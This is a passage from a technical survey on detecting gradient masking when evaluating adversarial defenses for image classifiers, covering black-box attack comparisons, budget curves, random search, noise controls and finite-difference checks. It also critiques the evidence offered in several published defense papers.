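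The training barely changed what the front end does to an image, but it made PGD almost ineffective. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered the accuracy of the defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by 1 to 4 points, and by at most 10 points on any of the three datasets. The gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack did better but still left accuracy between 65% and 85% on CIFAR-10. Boytsov and colleagues also used a variant of BPDA that skips the front end when computing the gradient, which works because the front end returns nearly the same image it receives. This attack left at most 3% accuracy on any single model.

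Tests for numerical faults in the gradients found none. No gradient was infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% of the gradient entries were below 0.01 in size, with or without the front end. The gradients did have more extreme values with the front end, but an evaluator who checked only for missing or vanishing gradients would have found nothing wrong.

On single models, the Square attack immediately exposed the masking. The first two rows below show this for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Zero-order PGD estimates the gradient from queries, much as SPSA does. The last two rows show randomized ensembles, which answer each query with one of three networks chosen at random. All figures are accuracies on 500 images at a budget of 8/255.

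| Model | No attack | PGD | Square | Zero-order PGD | BPDA variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | not run |
| One network with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Three networks at random | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | not run |
| Three networks at random, with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

With one network, the front end raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 88% but did not improve it under the black-box Square attack, which is close to a textbook case of gradient masking. As a control, Boytsov and colleagues also tested ordinary adversarially trained networks, where standard PGD was stronger than zero-order PGD, as expected. A ResNet-18 kept 42% accuracy under standard PGD and 53% under zero-order PGD.

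### How randomness disarms the comparison

The defense in the table's third row has no front end and negligible masking, since PGD reduces its accuracy to 2%. Yet Square leaves accuracy at 76%. Query attacks compare scores, and in a randomized ensemble two scores may differ because different networks produced them. When this happens, Square keeps changes that only seemed to help. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues named randomized models as the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail.

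In the fourth row, the front ends hamper PGD and the randomness hampers Square. Square still beats PGD by 15 points, so the check flags gradient masking, but Square leaves accuracy at 74% when the true robust accuracy is 3% or less. On ImageNet, the randomness alone wasn't enough to stop Square, which cut accuracy to 2% on a random ensemble of plain ResNet-18 networks, but only to 48% once the networks had front ends.

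The signal almost disappears when the classifier behind the front end is itself adversarially trained. Boytsov and colleagues trained one at a budget of 2/255 and attacked it at 8/255:

| Model | No attack | Gradient-based attacks | After adding Square | Transfer from the classifier without front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network with front end | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Three networks at random, with front ends | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

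Of the 500 images, Square broke 257 that the gradient-based attacks had failed to break on the single network, but only 8 on the ensemble. An evaluator could easily attribute those 8 to chance and report a robust accuracy of about 90%. The transfer attack revealed the defense's gradient masking because its surrogate was the target with only the front end removed.

Standard tools don't reliably prevent this mistake. RobustBench excludes randomized models, but researchers can still run AutoAttack on them. AutoAttack then prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues describe as easy to miss, and recommends its version for randomized defenses. That version averages gradients with EOT but omits the black-box attack Square, so switching to it removes the black-box comparison.

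Randomness alone doesn't defeat gradient-based attacks. Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles of three different architectures without front ends, so that a perturbation for one network wouldn't automatically fool the others. These ensembles kept about 65% accuracy under plain PGD but between 29% and 47% under AutoAttack, slightly below the average accuracy of the individual networks under PGD. The ensembles with front ends stayed accurate because masking made the averaged gradient useless too.

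A query attack can also fail on a model with no defense. Zero-order PGD left an undefended vision transformer with 60% accuracy on ImageNet, where standard PGD left 0%. Boytsov and colleagues ran the zero-order attack for only ten steps, and ImageNet images are large. The same attack left 62% accuracy on the model with the front end, so that result is almost no evidence about the defense.

### Why weak transfer is poor evidence

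Defense papers often treat a transfer attack that is weaker than white-box attacks as proof that the defense does not mask gradients. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) transferred FGSM and seven-step PGD examples from two surrogates, one with the target's architecture and one with a different architecture. Accuracy stayed close to its level on clean images, and the paper concludes that this "confirms that there is no issue of gradient masking". *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reaches the same conclusion because black-box attacks did worse than white-box ones. Its surrogate was a normally trained network with the target's architecture.

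A weak transfer attack would rule out gradient masking only if transfer attacks always did well against defenses that mask their gradients. The attacks of Uesato and colleagues show that they don't always do so. The high-level guided denoiser had won a competition against more than 100 black-box attacks that weren't designed for it. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network barely reduced its accuracy, but PGD on the full model reduced it to zero. The denoiser's gradients were usable, so the transfer attack was weak even without masking. PixelDefend resisted transfer just as well, with 75% accuracy, but its gradients were useless to an attacker. A weak transfer attack therefore can't show whether a defense masks its gradients.

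The choice of surrogate matters most when the target is adversarially trained, because examples made on a normally trained network exploit weaknesses that adversarial training may have removed, while the target can still have others. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) used a better design, with some surrogates that had the defense and some that didn't. Both of the defense papers above also ran Square, which attacks the target itself and so provides stronger evidence than their transfer results. However, the second paper's defense uses random noise, which makes a weak Square attack harder to interpret.

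*Fluently Lying* uses transfer attacks to check for masking in a harder case, a detector called EMS-YOLO. The detector is a spiking network, whose neurons send only zeros and ones. These signals have no usable derivative, so training replaces it with a smooth approximation, which is itself a reason to check for masking. Another reason is that a stronger attack did less damage than a weaker one: 100-step APGD cut the detector's accuracy by 89.4%, while ten steps of PGD cut it by 92.0%. The paper argues against masking mainly on the grounds that transfer attacks had little effect, because it treats transfer attacks beating white-box attacks as the primary signature of obfuscated gradients.

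The main text reports the transfer results as an index, the percentage of accuracy lost minus the percentage of detections lost. An attack that does nothing scores zero, but so does one that eliminates all detections and all accuracy, which means the index can't show that an attack had no effect. Transfer into EMS-YOLO scored $-13$ or lower, so the percentage of detections lost was at least 13 points higher than the percentage of accuracy lost.

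Even if the transfer attacks had no real effect, the most likely reason is that the detectors differ too much in architecture and in how their neurons encode signals. The paper reports that examples made on EMS-YOLO were equally ineffective against the other detectors, yet white-box PGD makes two of those lose 99.2% of their detections at half the budget. Transfer between these models evidently fails even on easy targets, so its failure on EMS-YOLO doesn't show that EMS-YOLO's gradients are reliable.

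The paper's conclusion is still plausible for other reasons. The attack loss was the sum of the detector's confidence scores, not a measure of accuracy, so an attack that lowers it further should remove more detections. APGD, the stronger attack, removed 89.0% of them, while ten-step PGD removed 29.0%. PGD also reduced accuracy from 0.528 to 0.042, which would be unlikely if its gradients were useless.

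## Raising the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero

For two of the five checks, the evaluator reruns the same attack with a larger perturbation budget instead of comparing it with a second attack. The success rate should rise with the budget and reach 100% once the attacker may change the image without limit.

### What has to happen as the budget grows

Since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, for $\epsilon_1 < \epsilon_2$

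$$R(\epsilon_2) \le R(\epsilon_1).$$

True robust accuracy never rises with the budget, but measured accuracy can, because an attack may search a larger region less well. Suppose PGD leaves 40% accuracy at 8/255 and 45% at 16/255. At 16/255 it has missed adversarial examples for at least 5% of the images, since every perturbation it found at 8/255 is still allowed. The evaluator can correct the measurement by counting an image as misclassified at every budget above the smallest one where the attack succeeded. This correction hides any rise in measured accuracy, so the evaluator should check for rises before applying it.

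The other expectation concerns very large budgets. At a budget of 0.5, where the attacker can turn every test image uniform grey, a deterministic classifier gives the grey picture one label, which is wrong for every image from any other class. With $k$ equally large classes,

$$R(0.5) \le \frac{1}{k},$$

or 10% on CIFAR-10. (If the result must be an ordinary 8-bit image, exact middle grey doesn't exist and the attacker needs 128/255.) This attack uses no gradient and no queries, so a measured accuracy above 10% at this budget means that the attack did worse than painting the picture grey.

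Every image can be perturbed into the grey picture, but any two images can also be perturbed into their own midpoint. If two images from different classes differ by at most $d$ in every pixel, a budget of $d/2$ is enough to move both to their midpoint, where the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them.

With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace a test image with any other image. If the model ever outputs two different labels, at least one of them is wrong for any given test image, and the attacker can submit an image that receives it. So $R(1) = 0$ unless the model gives every input the same label, in which case it keeps 10% accuracy on ten balanced classes. Neither bound applies at 64/255, because a budget of about 0.25 doesn't allow every image.

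### Models that reject inputs or answer at random

Some defenses can refuse to classify an input. If the evaluator counts a refusal as a success for the defense, the grey bound no longer holds, because the model can refuse the grey picture. An attack with a budget of 1 can still reduce accuracy to zero as long as the model accepts inputs under at least two labels. However, an attack that follows the gradient now has to find an image that the model both accepts and misclassifies.

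In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem with deep neural rejection, a defense that adds a "rejected" class to a classifier. The attack originally used to evaluate the defense failed on all ten images they tried, even with no limit on the perturbation, partly because it sometimes got stuck in the rejection class. When they added steps and made the attack avoid that class, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 75% to 3%, so the unbounded failure had been a correct warning about the original attack.

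Randomness has the opposite effect on the two bounds. Suppose a randomized classifier gives the grey picture label $c$ with probability $p_c$. Averaged over $k$ balanced classes, its accuracy on that picture is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c} p_c = \frac{1}{k},$$

so the grey bound still holds on average. But accuracy at a budget of 1 need not reach zero. A classifier that ignores its input 20% of the time and picks one of ten labels at random is right at least 2% of the time on any image. Even a perfect attack would leave about 2% accuracy if the evaluator tried each image once. If the attacker may try 100 times and needs only one error, that remainder vanishes.

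Both bounds also assume that the attacker can change the input freely. An attack on a malware detector may only be able to add objects to a program, so it may not be able to make every program pass as harmless. Accuracy can still be plotted against the budget, measured as the number of added objects. For a linear detector of Android malware, Pintor and colleagues measured 58% robust accuracy with up to 5 added objects and 0% with up to 25.

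### Drawing the curve

A useful set of budgets is 0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 255, each divided by 255. The zero budget gives the baseline accuracy without an attack. Using the same images at every budget lets the evaluator look for images that are misclassified at 8/255 but classified correctly at 16/255, which average accuracy can hide.

The step size has to grow with the budget so that the attack can still reach the edge. For $n$ steps, a reasonable choice is

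$$\alpha = \frac{2\epsilon}{n},$$

which lets a pixel reach the edge in half the steps and leaves the rest for changes of direction. With 40 steps, this gives 0.4/255 at a budget of 8/255 and 12.75/255 at the full range.

Pintor and colleagues re-examined an ensemble defense whose original evaluation used ten steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031. The attack could move a pixel by at most 0.03, so removing the limit would have made no difference. They found that the unbounded version failed on three of ten images, and they attributed this to a lack of convergence. With 100 steps, robust accuracy at the original budget fell from 48% to 0%, so the network's gradients were usable.

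If a properly scaled attack still produces a flat curve, masking is a much better explanation. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested defenses that compress and reconstruct each image before an ImageNet classifier sees it. One of these defenses, Hyperprior, had 79.20% accuracy without an attack. Under 400-step white-box PGD, it kept 78.92% at 4/255, 79.18% at 8/255 and 77.84% at 16/255. The rise from 4/255 to 8/255 is only 13 of 5,000 images, but accuracy barely falls even at 16/255. When they used BPDA, computing gradients through a network trained to imitate the compressor, accuracy at 4/255 dropped to 0.98%.

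Accuracy may also fall and then level off above zero. If the gradient is exactly zero on 30% of the images, for example, PGD started from the original image never moves those images, and accuracy settles at about 30% however large the budget. A fixed step size produces a similar plateau once the budget exceeds the distance the attack can travel. An evaluator can rule that out first, then examine only the images the model still classifies correctly.

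### Two published curves

Defense papers often report a few points on this curve as evidence against masking. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does so for PART, a form of adversarial training that perturbs unimportant pixels less. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* does so for MAN, which adds a second network to correct the labels that an attack flips. Both defenses use a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD at 8/255.

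| Budget | PART, 20-step PGD | MAN, 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 43.65% | 44.83% |
| 16/255 | 10.70% | 26.59% |
| 32/255 | 0.49% | 14.66% |
| 64/255 | 0% | 8.12% |
| Unbounded | 0% | 0% |

Both curves pass the checks, since accuracy keeps falling until it reaches zero, but PART's accuracy falls much faster than MAN's. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 removes three quarters of PART's accuracy and about two fifths of MAN's. At 32/255, PART's accuracy is almost zero, while MAN's is still a third of its value at 8/255.

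The step size could explain part of this. The MAN evaluation lists a single PGD step size, 0.007, so 40 steps move a pixel by at most 0.28. That is nine times a budget of 8/255 but only 1.1 times a budget of 64/255. If the attack starts from the original image, a pixel that moves the wrong way more than twice could no longer reach the edge of the larger budget.

This doesn't explain the gap at 16/255, where the attack's steps could add up to more than four times the budget. PART's attack may even have been able to move pixels less far. If it used the step size from PART's training, 2/255, its 20 steps could move a pixel by only 40/255, yet it caused nearly every image to be misclassified at 32/255.

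AutoAttack results suggest that the defense itself is the cause. At 8/255, AutoAttack left PART with 41.74% accuracy, 1.9 points below the PGD figure, and MAN with 39.43%, 5.4 points below. The gaps for their baselines, which were ordinary adversarially trained networks, were 2.1 and 3.4 points respectively, so only MAN widened the gap. MAN's advantage over its baseline also shrank from 2.45 points under PGD to 0.42 under AutoAttack, which is less than the variation between training runs. Accuracy therefore fell more slowly with increasing budget on the defense where PGD misses more adversarial examples, although two networks are too few to establish a rule.

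Two other attacks on MAN, DDN and Carlini–Wagner, raise further doubt. Both look for the smallest change that fools the model, measured by straight-line distance between images (the $\ell_2$ norm). DDN left 10.63% accuracy and Carlini–Wagner left 43.17%, so Carlini–Wagner missed adversarial examples on at least 32% of the images. On the baseline, both attacks left less than 0.1%, which suggests that the stated limit of 0.5 hardly restrained them. If so, the Carlini–Wagner attack was nearly unbounded, and its failure on 43% of images is the warning sign that the unbounded PGD run didn't show. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* presents both results as gains in robustness.

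An unbounded PGD run can succeed for reasons unrelated to the gradient. If the attack begins at a random point within a budget of 1, its starting image is mostly noise, and the classifier will probably misclassify it before the first gradient step. An evaluator who wants to test the gradient should start from the original image, or at least record how many starting images are already misclassified.

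Milder masking may not show up in the curve. In *Multi-way Encoding for Robustness*, Kim, Bargal and colleagues (2019) found that attack success against their CIFAR-10 defense rose steadily with the budget and reached 100% when the budget was unlimited. But accuracy at 8/255 fell from 53.1% to 52.4% when they gave PGD more steps and 50 restarts. They called this a gradient masking effect that can occur in any deep network. They were concerned with the more severe kind, which gradient-free attacks break easily, and they found no sign of it.

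### When an unbounded attack fails

An unbounded attack that succeeds on fewer than 100% of images has certainly missed adversarial examples, but they may lie far from the original images. This matters for a result that Pintor and colleagues reported on six published robust classifiers. They used APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, with two different loss functions. For each model, they ran the attack on ten images with no perturbation limit and separately measured robust accuracy at 8/255 on 100 images.

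| Training method | Unbounded failures, out of 10 images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | 10 and 10 | 90% and 90% |
| Extra unlabeled data | 4 and 3 | 59% and 55% |
| Pruning | 4 and 4 | 62% and 57% |
| Weight perturbation | 4 and 3 | 62% and 59% |
| Margin maximization | 2 and 2 | 47% and 49% |
| Data augmentation | 4 and 5 | 64% and 65% |

In each cell, the first number comes from the cross-entropy loss and the second from the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable and suggested attacks adapted to each model, but they did not report a lower accuracy for any of the six.

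An attack that fails on four of ten images with an unlimited perturbation budget can greatly overestimate robust accuracy. This happened with a defense already known to be weak, k-winners-take-all, which makes the loss surface very noisy. The original attack failed on four of ten images without a limit, and a repaired attack reduced robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. On defensive distillation, also known to be weak, the original attack failed on all ten images, and the repair reduced robust accuracy from 95% to 1%.

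But the number of failures doesn't measure the size of the overestimate. The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all still failed on two of ten images with no limit on the perturbation, although the 9% accuracy it measured could be at most 9 points too high. Models can also break completely at the full budget and still look too robust at 8/255. Pintor and colleagues recorded no unbounded failure for a defense based on JPEG compression, but its accuracy later fell from 74% to 1%.

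The indicator, one of six that Pintor and colleagues compute, raises an alarm if the attack fails on even one of the ten images, so an attack that fails on 5% of images would trigger it about 40% of the time. Four failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

Robust networks don't always trigger the alarm. As a control, Pintor and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network that kept 48% accuracy at 8/255. They ran unbounded PGD for 100 steps of 0.03, enough to move a pixel across its whole range three times, and the attack succeeded on all ten images. The attack on the six models was APGD, however, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the attack.

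Intermediate budgets would make the six results much easier to interpret. The model trained with extra unlabeled data kept 59% accuracy at 8/255, and an unbounded attack on it failed on about 40% of a tiny sample. PART's accuracy was below 1% at 32/255. If the model trained with extra data behaves similarly, an attack at 32/255 would break almost every image, and those same perturbations would also be valid for an unbounded attack. The unbounded attack's failures would then be due to its search, which may move into flat regions far from the image. If accuracy instead stayed high at 32/255, the 8/255 figure would be much more suspect.

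For five of the six models, the unbounded failures are a reason to try other attacks but not evidence that the reported accuracy is far too high. But on the confidence-calibrated model, the unbounded attack failed on all ten images, and accuracy at 8/255 was 90%, far above the other five. Both results point to a problem with the attack.

### Arguing from large budgets to small ones

Räber and colleagues use the curve to argue that if a model consistently fails at large budgets, its accuracy at small budgets is more likely to be genuine. They reason that changing the budget doesn't affect gradient masking, because it only changes the size of the region the attack may search. They apply this to CRDR, a compression model with adjustable realism, meaning how closely its output resembles natural images. At a budget of 4/255, raising the realism increased accuracy under 400-step PGD from 7.68%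 to 19.22%. At 16/255, accuracy was close to zero in both settings.

PGD's success against CRDR at 16/255 shows that CRDR's gradients lead to some adversarial examples, which is evidence against severe masking. If the gradients had been as useless as Hyperprior's, PGD would have failed at this budget too.

PGD may succeed at a large budget and still miss the closest adversarial examples. Suppose an image has one adversarial example at a distance of 6/255 and another, in a different direction, at 20/255. If the gradient points towards the second, PGD fails at 8/255 and succeeds at 32/255. A measured accuracy of zero at a large budget therefore means that the true accuracy at that budget is also zero, but the measurement at a smaller budget could still overestimate accuracy by any amount.

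CRDR with high realism shows how large such an overestimate can be. Its accuracy on the same 5,000 images was 62.02% without an attack.

| PGD steps | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% | 24.36% | 13.86% |
| 50 | 23.30% | 10.86% | 4.06% |
| 100 | 20.84% | 8.86% | 2.54% |
| 400 | 19.22% | 6.46% | 1.30% |

After 50 attack steps, the model has clearly failed at 16/255, with about 4% accuracy left. But its measured accuracy of 10.86% at 8/255 is at least two thirds too high, as the 400-step attack shows. An evaluator who relied on the failure at 16/255 would have accepted this wrong number. It is too high because the 50-step attack hadn't converged, which doesn't necessarily indicate masking. Accuracy at 8/255 was 7.46% after 200 steps and was still falling at 400.

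Other results in *Keep It Real* also conflict with the premise that masking doesn't depend on the budget. Räber and colleagues compared PGD using the true gradient with the BPDA attack that uses an imitation of the compressor, by default with ten steps. Against ELIC, another compression model, the true gradient was slightly more effective at 4/255, leaving 16.43% accuracy, compared with 17.98% for BPDA. At 8/255 BPDA was more effective, leaving 4.98%, compared with 9.01% for the true gradient. Against CRDR with high realism, the true gradient was more effective by 11.7 points at 4/255 but by only 2.7 at 8/255, and BPDA was sometimes more effective at 16/255. Räber and colleagues suggest that masking may increase at 16/255, where images look less like the ones the compressor was built for.

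Masking can be worst close to the image, as it was for the Inception v3 network trained on single-step examples. An attack confined to a small budget may stay inside the masked region, while a larger budget allows longer steps that can carry the attack out. Success at 16/255 would be stronger evidence that the attack also works at 4/255 if masking always grew with the budget, because the attack would then have succeeded under worse conditions.

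## Random search, noise controls and finite differences

Random sampling is the crudest of the five checks. The evaluator takes an image on which the gradient-based attack failed, draws random points within the perturbation budget, and has the model classify each one. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 points or more. If the model misclassifies any of them, the attack missed an adversarial example within the budget.

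### What 100,000 random points can detect

Let $p$ be the fraction of the allowed region that is adversarial. The chance that $N$ independent draws include at least one adversarial example is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

| Adversarial fraction | Chance of a hit in 100,000 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 3 million |
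| 1 in ten million | 1% | 30 million |

So 100,000 draws without a hit rule out, with 95% confidence, only fractions above about 3 in 100,000.

The linear model behind FGSM gives an idea of how small the fraction usually is. With $n$ inputs and weights of equal size $m$, FGSM shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. If each pixel instead moves by a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, the changes mostly cancel out, and the output typically shifts by $\epsilon m\sqrt{n/3}$ (one standard deviation). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, FGSM's shift is 96 times the typical random one.

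The largest shift among 100,000 random draws is about 4.3 standard deviations, or 4.4% of FGSM's shift. At a budget of 8/255, random sampling would therefore probably succeed only on images that FGSM could break at 0.36/255. If an image needs even half the budget, no feasible number of draws would be enough. Moving every pixel by the full $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ raises the 4.4% only to 7.7%, and Carlini and colleagues ask for noise "of the correct norm". Unequal weights also narrow the gap between random sampling and FGSM somewhat.

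On a network with useful gradients, gradient steps find adversarial examples long before random noise does. If noise finds one for an image on which PGD found none, PGD went badly wrong. Randomized defenses are an exception, because they occasionally misclassify even unchanged images. If such a model misclassifies an unchanged image once in 10,000 tries, 100,000 noisy copies will produce about ten errors even if the noise has no effect. The evaluator can measure this baseline error rate by submitting the unchanged image 100,000 times.

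A random search that finds no adversarial examples is only weak evidence against gradient masking, though defense papers do cite such failures. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) ran 50-step PGD with 100 random restarts on CIFAR-10 images, then tried 100,000 noise patterns on each image that survived. The model classified all the noisy images correctly. The paper cites this result, along with the weak performance of SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries, as "confirming the absence of gradient masking".

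Testing many images makes random search more likely to find an adversarial example. If 500 images survived and one ten-millionth of the region around each were adversarial, 50 million draws in total would almost certainly hit at least one adversarial point. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar total, about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand samples each. But the linear calculation suggests that the adversarial fraction is typically too small to detect with this many samples.

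### Sampling in stages

Random sampling can miss failures even on a tiny network. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used a six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network is small enough for formal verification, which had shown that 172 of 500 properties had counterexamples. Ten billion random samples per property found counterexamples for 164 of those 172.

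Their alternative, adaptive multi-level splitting, found counterexamples for all 172. It draws 10,000 random points and keeps the 10% that came closest to violating the property. It copies these until there are 10,000 points again and moves each copy by a random walk of 1,000 steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level reached. Then it repeats the selection. Each round reaches a region about a tenth as large as the last, so a region that fills one billionth of the space takes about nine rounds. A typical run took around 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

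For image classifiers, the method needs no gradient because it measures distance from violation by the classification margin, which it computes from the model's scores. Like Square, another guided random search, it fails if a defense hides those scores. In one MNIST experiment, Webb and colleagues stopped searching once the estimated fraction of counterexamples fell below $e^{-250}$, about 1 in $10^{108}$, and treated it as zero. They warn that an adversary may exploit counterexamples rarer than any such threshold, or ones that random sampling has zero probability of hitting.

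### Replacing the gradient with noise

Another test replaces the gradient inside the attack with noise. Räber and colleagues tried this on Hyperprior, the compression defense whose accuracy barely fell as the budget grew. They ran 400 steps of PGD on 5,000 ImageNet images, once with the true gradient and once with a random vector. The rest of the attack was the same, so any advantage from using the true gradient should come from the information in it.

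| Budget | Accuracy with the true gradient | Accuracy with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.20% | 79.20% |
| 2/255 | 79.06% | 79.10% |
| 4/255 | 78.92% | 79.22% |
| 8/255 | 79.18% | 78.74% |
| 16/255 | 77.84% | 76.58% |

Against Hyperprior, PGD with the true gradient never beat PGD with noise by more than 0.3 points, and at 16/255 noise succeeded on 63 more images. Hyperprior's gradient was therefore useless to PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had made a one-step version of this comparison on Inception v3 and found that a random half-step prepared the attack better than a gradient half-step.

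A perfectly robust model would produce the same pattern, because neither attack could succeed. The control therefore needs separate evidence that adversarial examples exist. Two ten-step attacks provide this evidence for Hyperprior. PGD on the classifier alone reduced the defended model's accuracy to 48.76% at 4/255, and BPDA, which treated the compressor as if it returned its input unchanged, reduced it to 10.94%. Both attacks lowered accuracy far more than 400 steps with the true gradient did.

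The comparison is also uninformative at very large budgets, because noise alone destroys the picture. It is most informative at intermediate budgets, where adversarial examples exist but noise rarely finds them. The type of noise also matters. If the attack draws new random signs at every step, the changes to each pixel partly cancel, and after 400 steps a pixel is only about 20 step lengths from its starting value. Using the same random signs at every step moves every pixel to the edge of the budget, which makes a stronger baseline.

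An attack that beats random noise may still be too weak to measure robustness accurately. Räber and colleagues report the noise control only for Hyperprior, but CRDR, their compressor with adjustable realism, would almost certainly have passed it. Even ten-step PGD broke many images at 4/255, so the gradient clearly carried information. But at high realism, 400 steps lowered accuracy by almost 17 points more than ten steps did. An evaluator who stopped after ten steps and a successful noise control would have reported far too high an accuracy.

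### Comparing the gradient with a measured slope

If a gradient is correct, it gives the slope of the loss in every direction, and an evaluator can measure that slope without running an attack. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and a small distance $\eta$,

$$v\cdot\nabla_x L(x) \approx \frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}.$$

The left side is the directional derivative, which comes from the computed gradient. The right side, the finite difference, needs only two evaluations of the loss.

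Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used this comparison to argue that their defense, DRIFT, doesn't mask gradients. It places a few small trainable filters in front of an ImageNet classifier and applies one at random. Training makes the gradients through different filters point in different directions, so an attacker who averages them gets a poor signal. Guesmi and Shafique credit the check to Athalye and colleagues, although it isn't one of the five. They tested a vision transformer along ten random directions per image, using the same random filters for both loss evaluations.

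| Distance $\eta$ | Median mismatch | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0056 | 0.026 |
| 0.001 | 0.0077 | 0.025 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0048 | 0.041 |

They concluded that the gradients were informative. But the mismatches look small mainly because the slopes are small. The median gradient had a length of 1.67. If the inputs have the usual size for this model, 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, each image has 150,528 values, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The typical slope along it is about

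$$\frac{1.67}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.004,$$

which is no larger than the median mismatch. Had the true gradient been exactly what they computed, replacing it with zeros would have produced mismatches of about this size too. Numerical error may also contribute. At the smallest distance, an error of one millionth in the difference between the two losses changes the measured slope by 0.005.

Measuring the slope along the gradient would be much more convincing, because the predicted slope there is 1.67 and a mismatch of 0.005 would be negligible.

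The comparison also used BPDA, with each filter replaced by the identity when computing the gradient. The left side of the formula then uses an approximate gradient, and the check tests whether it matches the model's real slope. A good match would mean that the approximation is accurate near the image, but a poor match would not be evidence about the true gradient, which can be computed because DRIFT's filters are smooth enough. The true gradient also made the attack stronger. PGD left the vision transformer with 56.74% accuracy when it averaged true gradients over random filters, and 64.17% when it used the BPDA approximation.

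Without a stand-in, the finite-difference check mostly tests the software, which is useful because bugs are common. The evaluation code for the SABRE defense wrapped a differentiable filter in BPDA, and measuring the slope would probably have exposed the poor gradient before anyone ran an attack.

Even perfect agreement shows only that the gradient is correct near the image. The largest distance in the DRIFT check was 0.01, while a perturbation that moves every pixel by 4/255 has a length of about 6.1, roughly 600 times as far. PGD can follow a correct gradient and still get stuck in a local optimum. A defense that rounds pixels can also pass the check, because its gradient is zero and the slope measured over a tiny distance usually is too. The discrepancy appears only when $\eta$ is large enough to push pixels across a rounding threshold. An evaluator should therefore increase $\eta$ towards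 the size of the budget and note where the computed and measured slopes start to differ.

A defense can pass the finite-difference check even when its robust accuracy is overstated, as happened in Guesmi and Shafique's evaluation of DRIFT. Their main attacks averaged five random gradients per step. On the vision transformer at 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 57.62% with five gradients to 44.39% with ten and 38.57% with twenty, so the five-gradient figure was at least 19 points too high. Because DRIFT has only a few filters, an attacker could also compute the gradient through each one and take the exact average.

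### Accuracy under Gaussian noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) proposes testing a defense by adding Gaussian noise to the images and checking whether the defended model classifies them better than the undefended one. This test needs neither a gradient nor an attack.

The argument starts again from a linear model. Suppose noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel value causes errors at a rate $\mu$ around some image. The straight-line distance from that image to the nearest error is then exactly

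$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10 the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times as far. A defense that really moves the decision boundary away should therefore make fewer errors in noise. If it only spoils the gradient, the boundary stays where it was and so does the error rate.

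Neural networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that most of the images they tested lay close to this line. They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any classifier. It implies that at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, provided $\mu$ is below one half. Errors in noise thus prove that adversarial examples exist near noisy images. The theorem doesn't extend to the clean image at the centre, which is the one that matters for robust accuracy.

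Ford and colleagues tried the test on six kinds of ImageNet defense that were already known to fail, including JPEG compression, pixel deflection and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. They describe all six as causing vanishing gradients, which isn't quite right, because Uesato and colleagues had broken one of them, the high-level guided denoiser, with ordinary PGD on the full model. The noise test showed that this defense added no robustness, whether or not it masked gradients.

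The test can also raise a false alarm. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network is robust to small perturbations, but it classified only 78.2% of images correctly in Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues explain that it learned to threshold its input. Thresholding removes small changes to a pixel but not those large enough to cross the threshold, so the linear approximation fails.

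Small technical details can outweigh the difference between the models being compared. One ImageNet network trained on noise had 57% accuracy on images with severe Gaussian noise, but 10% on the same noisy images after JPEG compression. The defended and undefended models therefore have to receive identical files.

A defense can also pass a noise test by training on noise, which improves robustness only moderately. On CIFAR-10 images with speckle noise, an ordinary network had 62.8% accuracy, an adversarially trained one 81.8%, and one trained on mild Gaussian noise 91.1%. But the adversarially trained network did better than the noise-trained one under PGD. Adding noise training to a defense with masked gradients would therefore raise its accuracy on noisy images without removing the masking.

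## Plotting and measuring the loss around an input

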